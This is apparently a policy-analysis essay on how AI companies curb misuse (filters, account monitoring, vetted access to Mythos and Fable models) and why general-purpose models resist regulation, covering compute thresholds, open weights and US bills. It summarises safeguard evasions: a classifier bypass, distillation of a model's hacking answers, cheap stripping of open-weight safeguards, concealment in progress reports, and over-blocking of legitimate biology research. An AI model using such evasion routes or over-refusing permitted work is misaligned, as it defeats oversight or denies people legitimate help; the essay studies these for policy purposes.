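In two of the cases, the filter detected dangerous work. In one, it blocked help with a grant application for research that could have made the chikungunya virus more harmful. In the other, a researcher planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but the filters on the stronger models kept this work on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were among the weakest models Anthropic offered. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mostly clerical help, and much less help than a stronger model would have given. This kind of control works only while the least protected models remain poor at biology, so a company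 that improves its cheaper models has to improve their filters as well.

In the third case, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The filter allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although Anthropic notes that the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

The last two cases concerned toxins that could lead to painkillers or to poisons. The filter let most of this work through because Anthropic had built it to keep novices away from known biological weapons, and these users were experts working on new compounds. One user had Claude keep a toxin's identity vague in progress reports. That might suggest concealment, but scientists also keep unpublished work confidential.

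Anthropic concludes that a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm" when a user's intent can't be reliably identified. A stricter classifier would have blocked the toxin work along with any painkillers it might produce, and a looser one would have allowed more of the virus research. The company also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Blocking all of these institutions would have stopped much harmless work too.

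Anthropic responds by checking the user as well as the request. This helps if the user's institution is known to work on weapons, but it would help less with a programme like Biopreparat, whose staff could have produced genuine qualifications and sincere explanations.

### Watching accounts over time

A company can learn more about a user's purpose by reading many requests together. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange and immediately discards it will miss the pattern. Such a system could also miss a thief using a customer's stolen access key, because the thief's requests might look normal unless they are compared with the customer's usual ones.

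In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30-day storage of all traffic on its most capable models, including traffic from businesses whose data it had not previously kept. Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, objected that they couldn't use the models with sensitive information. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported in early September that the company was backing down, a month after OpenAI had announced its own way of monitoring for misuse without keeping customers' data.

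Under Anthropic's new arrangement, a business can store the records in its own cloud account, where automated systems scan them for signs of serious misuse. The warnings go to the business, whose staff can review them instead of Anthropic's. This should work well against a thief using a bank's stolen key, because the bank wants to stop the thief. It is a weaker safeguard if the customer is misusing the model. Eligible customers can also use the models without any storage until the new system is ready, so Anthropic has, for now, given up some of the information it said effective detection required.

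### Location checks, bans and warnings

Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China, Russia or Iran, yet many of its September cases involved users there. When it sees signs that someone is connecting from one of these countries or reselling access, it can demand proof of identity and ban anyone who doesn't provide it. Such checks catch some people, but the cases show that many others used the models for weeks or months.

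The June bypass also led the US government to order Anthropic, on 12 June, to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. A company that serves the general public may have a user's email address and payment card details but not their passport, and learning more would mean collecting more data from millions of people who have done nothing wrong.

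Banning an account stops only future help to that account. The operator of the service behind the chikungunya request returned within days, and Claude later gave editorial help with written material from the same research. Mali's phone-surveillance system kept running on local models after Anthropic banned the consultant who built it. Bans achieve more when they come early. Anthropic caught the Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor while its platform was still a pilot, and found no evidence that the later stages of its surveillance had reached real targets. Anthropic can't know whether the vendor finished the work with another company's model.

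Warnings from outsiders help companies find misuse that their own systems overlook. OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat offender on OpenAI's service, which led Anthropic to the marketer in Kenya who was posing as ordinary citizens. Investigators who track the Wagner group alerted Anthropic to the Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic. Anthropic also sends its findings to other AI companies and to governments, which matters because users who run into strong safeguards on one model may switch to another. Employees of the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to train their own model on Fable's answers to hacking problems. Anthropic says its safeguards made this so unproductive that they gave up and switched to its older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, which they thought had weaker safeguards.

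### Project Glasswing and the two versions of one model

Vetted access lets a company assess users before giving them the model. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company decided not to sell it to the public. Instead, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing to find and fix flaws in important software.

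By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and they had to meet its security requirements. It estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

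A week later Anthropic released one model under two names. Fable 5 came with the new filters and was available to everyone. Mythos 5 had some of the filters removed and went only to vetted users. Anthropic has kept this division. Security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. For most other work, the public model performs almost as well. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and the gap came from tasks that triggered the filters.

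OpenAI has a similar system. It vetted security researchers and gave them a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes.

Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September cases involved Fable or Mythos. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the cases cover December 2025 to August 2026 and Fable 5 was on sale for only about two of those months.

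Vetting solves only part of the problem. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, approved teams get looser safeguards for legitimate work on systems they are authorised to protect, but the company still has to trust them about which systems those are. Every approved organisation is also a possible target for thieves. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. He tried more than a dozen routes to the model, and all failed.

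### What caution costs other people

When Fable 5 came out, its filters were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average doesn't reflect a biologist's experience, because Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology questions. Patients asking about laboratory results and students learning about cells also got the weaker model. An update in August reduced these interruptions by about 85%, but Anthropic said Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

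Anthropic argues that it would otherwise have had to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the filter. Its tests also suggested that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they couldn't find elsewhere. That is a stronger reason for a wide safety margin than the June bypass, since weaker models could already do what the bypass unlocked. But a wide margin also hinders researchers working on treatments, and delaying a drug harms patients.

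Monitoring reduces the privacy even of people who never trigger a filter, and users with the least bargaining power are watched most closely. Anthropic already kept ordinary subscribers' conversations before June, when it began storing business data too. It says it deletes that business data after 30 days in almost all cases, records every time a person looks at it and doesn't use it for training. Large customers still negotiated a way to keep their records under their own control, while the June policy continues to apply to other subscribers who use these models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

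Vetted access also gives a few AI companies power over their customers' competitors and over public safety. Axios reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security firms had reason to worry about being left out, as shares in several of them fell 5% to 11% after Fortune (2026) revealed that the model existed. Axios notes that selective access lets AI companies make money from dangerous abilities while keeping those abilities away from criminals.

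Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It had given access to about a thousandth of that number. Choosing organisations whose failure would affect the most people is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but it leaves a small hospital relying on its suppliers to find the flaws and on its own staff to install the fixes. The later verification programmes let more defenders apply, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

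The US government has some influence over these choices. It approved the first American organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 in June, and Anthropic consults it about expanding access. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that many experts want governments to regulate the technology instead of relying on the industry to police itself. Anthropic has also called for binding rules that apply equally to all the leading developers.

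## Why capability bundles are harder to regulate than narrow tools

Anyone who writes binding rules for AI models must first decide which models the rules cover. Governments have decades of practice regulating weapons parts and some practice regulating spyware, but each of those products does one job. Because a general-purpose model does many, most of them harmless, it is harder to say what makes it dangerous, what its developer should remove and which authority should be in charge.

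### A guidance unit, a spyware product and a model

The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement among 35 countries, covers guidance sets that make large missiles accurate to within 3.33% of their range. At 300 km, that means at least half the missiles would land within 10 km of the target. An exporter can look up this threshold, and an inspector can have an engineer check whether a guidance set meets it.

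Spyware has no comparable number, so control lists define it by what its maker designed it to do. Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group, takes over a phone and copies its contents. Israel's defence ministry licenses its sale to foreign governments. In November 2021 the United States put NSO on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to listed organisations. Researchers have traced Pegasus through the servers it uses and the marks it leaves on phones. NSO can cut off a customer, and phone makers can fix the flaws Pegasus relies on.

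| What a regulator can do | Missile guidance unit | Commercial spyware | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| List it | By accuracy and range | By the purpose of its design | Only by indirect measures or test scores |
| License it | Sale by sale | Customer by customer | Through the provider, if the model is hosted |
| Inspect it | On a test bench | By examining the code and infected phones | By sampling its abilities, never all of them |
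| Trace it | Through shipping records and serial numbers | Through servers and marks on phones | Through accounts, but not once people copy and rename the weights |
| Recall it | By seizing units or withholding parts | By ending the service or fixing the flaws | At once if hosted, never if the weights are public |

Narrow tools escape control too. The purchaser in Moscow was looking for intermediaries who would hide where the parts were going, and a spyware company can reopen under another name. A hosted model is easier to withdraw than a guidance unit, as Anthropic showed in June 2026 when it suspended two models for every customer. Open-weight models are much harder to withdraw. Withdrawal is also harder when the harm comes from several ordinary abilities working together, because a provider can't remove those without removing most of the product.

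### Control lists and the attempt to license weights

A control list works well when exporters can measure the feature that makes an item dangerous. The criminal who extorted at least 17 organisations used a model that could write programs, read financial records and compose letters. Much of the danger came from having all three abilities in one model, and no government could sensibly require a licence for software that reads financial records. CFG found in 2024 that the widely accepted international control lists did not explicitly name advanced AI models.

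In January 2025, during its last days, the Biden administration tried to add model weights to the US export control list. It published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule that was mostly about chips but also covered the weights of closed models, which developers keep private. The rule applied to closed models whose training had taken more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as an addition or a multiplication). Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, with exceptions for firms from close allies.

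The rule left out open-weight models and any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one. This avoided controlling models when foreigners could already download an equivalent. But it also meant that each more capable open-weight release would remove some closed models from the list.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

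Even if the rule had been in force, it would have missed nearly all the misuse on record. The missile team in Yemen and the consultant in Mali never had Claude's weights, but sent requests to a company and received answers. A control on weights is meant to stop a foreign state from getting its own copy and using it without a provider watching.

The government has since acted against particular companies and users. It put the Chinese developer Zhipu on the Entity List, and its June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Claude models lasted 18 days. Controls on weights don't stop foreign developers from copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China cites federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to do this with American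 models.

A list could instead use test scores rather than physical features or training records. A government could require a licence for models that score above a certain level. President Trump's June 2026 order comes close to this by having agencies select models through classified tests of cyber ability. A test score is a better specification than the size of a training run because it measures something people are worried about.

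A capability test measures one ability at a time, and its results are less stable than a guidance unit's accuracy. Britain's AI Security Institute found that models got further through simulated attacks when they could use more computing power, so the same model might fall below a regulatory threshold in a test that allows little computing power and above it in one that allows more. A regulator could reduce this problem by testing often and with ample computing power, but would still have to decide which combinations of abilities to test.

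### Removing the dangerous skill

Regulators can often get the makers of a narrow product to leave out the dangerous part. For example, makers of civilian satellite-navigation receivers have long built in limits that stop the devices working at missile speeds and altitudes without affecting drivers or hikers.

A similar limit is hard to imagine for programming. Repairing a software flaw and exploiting it both require finding and understanding it first. When Anthropic trained a classifier to block one way of getting Fable 5 to identify flaws, the classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Persuasion is no easier to divide, because a model that couldn't write a moving appeal for a fake charity would struggle to write one for a real charity.

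Biology provides the best evidence that removing a capability can work. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered material about dangerous biology out of the training data of several fairly small models. The models performed much worse on that subject but about as well on others. The effect also withstood as many as 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material. This matters especially for open-weight models, because users can undo most other safeguards.

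Filtering out dangerous knowledge suits a field that few customers need. A bank that buys a coding model won't miss virology, though a vaccine laboratory will. But filtering out the knowledge needed for intrusion would remove much of what the bank is paying for, since its engineers also have to find security flaws. Providers have responded by giving vetted customers a version with fewer restrictions. This keeps the useful skill available, but someone has to decide whom to trust, and nobody can do that for an open-weight model.

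### Training compute as a substitute for ability

Because ability is hard to specify, legislators have looked for something they can count, and most have chosen training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as how many people use it.

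American rules have used a figure ten times higher. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations until President Trump revoked it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, uses the same figure and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer cast doubt on that figure. He disclosed that most of the Claude models released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The company had expected otherwise. In March 2025 it said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below 10^26 but that future models would be much bigger (Willison, 2025).

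The disclosure covers most but not all of the year's models. A reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more. If so, the American threshold would catch the most dangerous models for now and miss those just behind them.

It may not do so for long. According to a guess in the same reply, new training methods in 2026 cut the compute needed for a given ability to about a third. If this happened every year, a model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^26 next year, 3.3 × 10^25 the year after and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after that. Lowering a threshold tenfold would then delay the problem by about two years.

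Anthropic has proposed such a reduction. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers since June. He said that relying only on the higher threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, outside the rules. He also expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That is some evidence of good faith, although Anthropic already has to follow EU rules that use a 10^25 threshold to sell its models in Europe.

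Compute is an especially poor measure of how capable a model is at any one task. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small open-weight model to be about as persuasive as a much larger one, and a compute threshold would not have flagged it.

Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies set common limits based partly on loss and not cross each one until they can better understand and monitor their models. Loss reflects training efficiency as well as scale, but it doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn much of their skill at science problems and code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ a lot in what they can do for a criminal.

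*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using training compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. Defenders of compute thresholds don't claim that compute measures danger. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, outsiders can check the estimate against the hardware used, and small companies avoid the paperwork. The AI Act uses compute in roughly this way.

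A filter can safely catch some harmless models, because later tests will clear them, but it must not miss dangerous ones, because nobody will test them. Kaplan's disclosure therefore weakens the case for setting the threshold at 10^26 much more than the case for having a filter at all. It also affects proposed international agreements to monitor large computing clusters, since backslashN fears that unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to be dangerous.

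### Weights that nobody can recall

A regulator can order a provider to withdraw or change a hosted model, but an order has little effect on existing copies of an open-weight model. How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

For cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in October. The House Homeland Security Committee's report claims that the assumption of a safe six-month lag "no longer holds" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. It cites an American developer's finding in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Five months is close to six, so this evidence doesn't show that the lag has disappeared. The American developer also has a commercial reason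 to stress the dangers of a free Chinese competitor.

Even so, the organisations in Project Glasswing had only five months to fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. By September anyone with suitable hardware could download one, and removing its safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars of computing, according to the committee's report.

The report also describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. It cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source security-testing tool from China that ran on an open-weight Chinese model. The case shows that criminals use these models against serious targets, though not what the attacker could have done with other tools.

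Other software is also hard to recall. In 2017 unknown hackers published attack software stolen from the US National Security Agency, and within weeks other people had used it to spread ransomware around the world. But that software depended on a particular flaw, which Microsoft had already fixed, so it became less useful as organisations installed the update. A model that can find new flaws remains useful after old ones are fixed.

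Some limits on misuse remain even after a model's weights are released. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through hosting companies, which can monitor customers and close accounts. Old models also become less dangerous as defenders improve. These limits mostly constrain casual offenders, since a state or a well-funded gang can buy the hardware. Organisations with outdated software also remain vulnerable to old models.

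Copies are also hard to trace. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into another product without disclosing where it came from. The committee's chairmen compare Chinese models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress set aside $5 billion to remove that equipment from American networks, but inspectors could at least find it.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model at the 10^25 threshold, a third is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which would cost far more than a few thousand dollars. The rule protects small businesses from duties they could not meet, but it does not cover people who cheaply remove a model's safeguards.

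The chairmen are mainly worried about American businesses' dependence on China. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that they single out Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also recommend building up American open-weight models, because they found none that were competitive on price and performance. These measures might protect the companies' data, but the bans wouldn't stop an extortion gang from using Chinese models, and a strong American open-weight model would be just as useful to it.

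### Divided authorities and the military exclusion

Guidance units mostly concern arms export officials, but misuse of a general-purpose model can concern several authorities at once. In the case of the Moscow purchaser, German officials would have been responsible for the magnetometer exports, and sanctions authorities for the intermediaries. But only an AI company in San Francisco could see the letters that concealed who the goods were for.

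CFG raises the same problem for chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, an international body, already works to stop their spread, whether or not AI is involved. But it may not have the expertise to judge a general-purpose model, and it is unclear whether the organisation or an AI regulator would act first.

International talks are also split between civilian and military AI, so a civilian model that ends up in a weapons programme gets little attention in either. Boulanin and colleagues note that negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology, largely left out how people might turn civilian AI into weapons, because military matters were beyond their scope. Talks on autonomous weapons have concentrated on AI that armed forces develop.

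The EU's AI Act contains a similar gap. It doesn't apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by public or private organisations. Under EU treaties, national security remains each member state's own responsibility. A company that sells the same model to civilians and to an army still has to meet the Act's requirements for the civilian product. But the Act doesn't govern how the army uses the model, and a version made only for the army can be exempt.

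Dividing responsibility for a technology among several authorities is normal, and often sensible. People use cars for robbery, smuggling and war, and nobody proposes a single authority for all three. Extortion is illegal whatever software the criminal uses, and police understand it better than an AI regulator would. Export officials, courts and data-protection authorities already deal with spyware.

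This answers the objection reasonably well for punishing offenders but is less convincing for prevention, because someone has to set requirements for a model before anyone knows which crime it will be used for. Still, governments can improve coordination without a new theory of what an AI model is. Divided authority therefore seems a less basic obstacle than the difficulty of specifying a bundle or recalling one.

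### Regulating uses and strengthening defences

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think regulating models to prevent misuse is mostly the wrong approach. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that whether an output is safe depends on the context, which the model often lacks. A fraudulent email may be worded identically to an honest marketing email, and be fraudulent because of the link or attachment the sender adds, or a lie about who sent it. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad purposes.

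Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences should be outside the model. Email services can filter fraudulent messages, banks can delay suspicious payments, and software companies can fix flaws. These defences work whether the attacker used a closed model, an open-weight one or no AI. Tests of models are still useful as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, and Narayanan and Kapoor want independent testers to lead this work.

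*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) also argues that a policy of keeping dangerous abilities from spreading leaves society unprepared if it fails, whereas stronger defences remain useful even if some of them fail. The policy has to succeed against everyone, which becomes harder as the abilities get cheaper, and it concentrates power in the few organisations allowed to have them.

Recent evidence supports much of this. The NCSC found that the autumn's AI-assisted attacks exploited no new weaknesses, so ordinary precautions would have helped. The earlier examples of the tender translation and the debt-collection messages also show how little an output can reveal about its purpose.

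But the argument from missing context was stronger in 2024, when most people used a model to produce one piece of text at a time. An agent that breaks into a network, reads the victim's accounts and writes the ransom note has most of the relevant context. Providers can also compare requests across weeks and user accounts. The model often still lacks context, as with the dating personas, but providers would give up a useful defence if they ignored the context they can see.

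Outside defences also don't protect everyone. People in Mali can't rely on their government to defend them from its own surveillance system. Someone whose old photographs reveal their home address can't easily make those photographs private again. Even in computer security, where defences are best developed, the incident response company Sygnia had to turn victims away in October. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that this is a reason to spend more on defence. It may also be a reason to slow the spread of an ability while defenders catch up.

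### A few large providers, or open weights

Another reason to doubt that bundles are harder to regulate is that a few companies develop the leading models, while many anonymous sellers in many countries supply criminal software. A government that wanted to regulate every hacking tool, translation program and fraud script separately would first have to find their makers. The developers of leading models are easy to find, and they have legal departments and a lot to lose. Changing one hosted model also changes every product built on it, so a single safeguard can protect against thousands of would-be offenders.

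Some legislators reason this way. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin as saying his bill focuses only on "the handful of companies" developing the most advanced models. The argument is strong for hosted models. The bans described earlier support it, since no comparable company could have cut off the buyers of an anonymous seller's malware.

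The weakness of supervising large providers is that offenders can switch to open-weight models. If supervision makes the providers stricter and open-weight models are about six months behind, a patient offender only has to wait half a year for the same capabilities. A few powerful companies can also influence their own regulation, and everyone who relies on them is exposed to their mistakes and to the governments that regulate them.

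Defenders of open weights consider that dependence a danger in itself. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5, customers lost both models for more than two weeks over a dispute that didn't involve most of them. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from a hospital that runs it on its own computers. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Such a restriction could stop future releases, but foreign companies could keep using the copies they already have because regulators can't recall them.

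Open weights also help security research, because researchers can examine a model's internal workings, test its safeguards and publish what they find without a company's permission. Outside experts couldn't do this with Mythos Preview, as Khlaaf complained.

American policy has generally accepted these arguments. In July 2024 a Commerce Department agency advised against restricting open weights for the time being, and recommended collecting evidence and preparing to act if the risks grew. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models. Since the agency gave its advice, open-weight models have appeared that can match a model that its developer refused to sell to the public.

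The case for openness allows for delayed or filtered releases. A developer could wait to publish a model until defenders had used an equally capable closed one for several months, or filter out a field such as dangerous virology before release. Delay would make researchers and small companies wait longer for the model. It would also work only if developers in both the United States and China agreed to it, since one early release would make the ability available.

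### Proposals before Congress

The main American proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced on 23 July with Democratic support. According to Ripon Advance, it would require independent audits, incident reports, assessments of catastrophic risk and published information about models, with duties that vary by developer size. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. An earlier bipartisan draft from Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's June report, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

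The bill is better suited to capability bundles than a control list is, because an auditor examining a developer's overall risk management can ask about combinations of abilities. Whether auditors would do so depends on the standards they have to meet. Rules based on developer size would be less effective against someone who combines several companies' models, as the dating studio did. In *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, Kelley (2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wants to add provisions on containing models after the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Those provisions would address how models behave during testing rather than how customers use them.

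Anthropic has circulated a competing draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Outside evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

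A large ransomware campaign might qualify as a cyberattack. The Malian surveillance system, the recruitment of informants in Syria and the dating personas would not fit any of the three sources. The damage threshold also suits single disasters better than many small crimes. California's SB 53, which has a similar threshold, counts only harm from a single incident. A thousand frauds that each cost $2 million would cause $2 billion in damage, but none would come close to the threshold. Yet enabling crime on that scale seems to be one of the things models do best.

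In the opinion article *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) calls Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators would certify themselves instead of needing a licence, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete to offer the least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could stop a model, and it could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe. That rigidity would be a particular problem for capability bundles, because nobody can predict which combination of abilities will matter. Hashim does prefer the draft's provisions on company security and containment failures.

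Both proposals would override state laws, including California's, on the most advanced models. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. After the criticism, the company said it would revise that part (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

Another bill would encourage the use of American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). It could reduce dependence on Chinese developers, but it would not limit what open-weight models can do and would probably increase the number in circulation.

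None of this was close to becoming law in the autumn. Eleven AI bills had passed House committees over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, and on 29 September leading AI executives instead signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).
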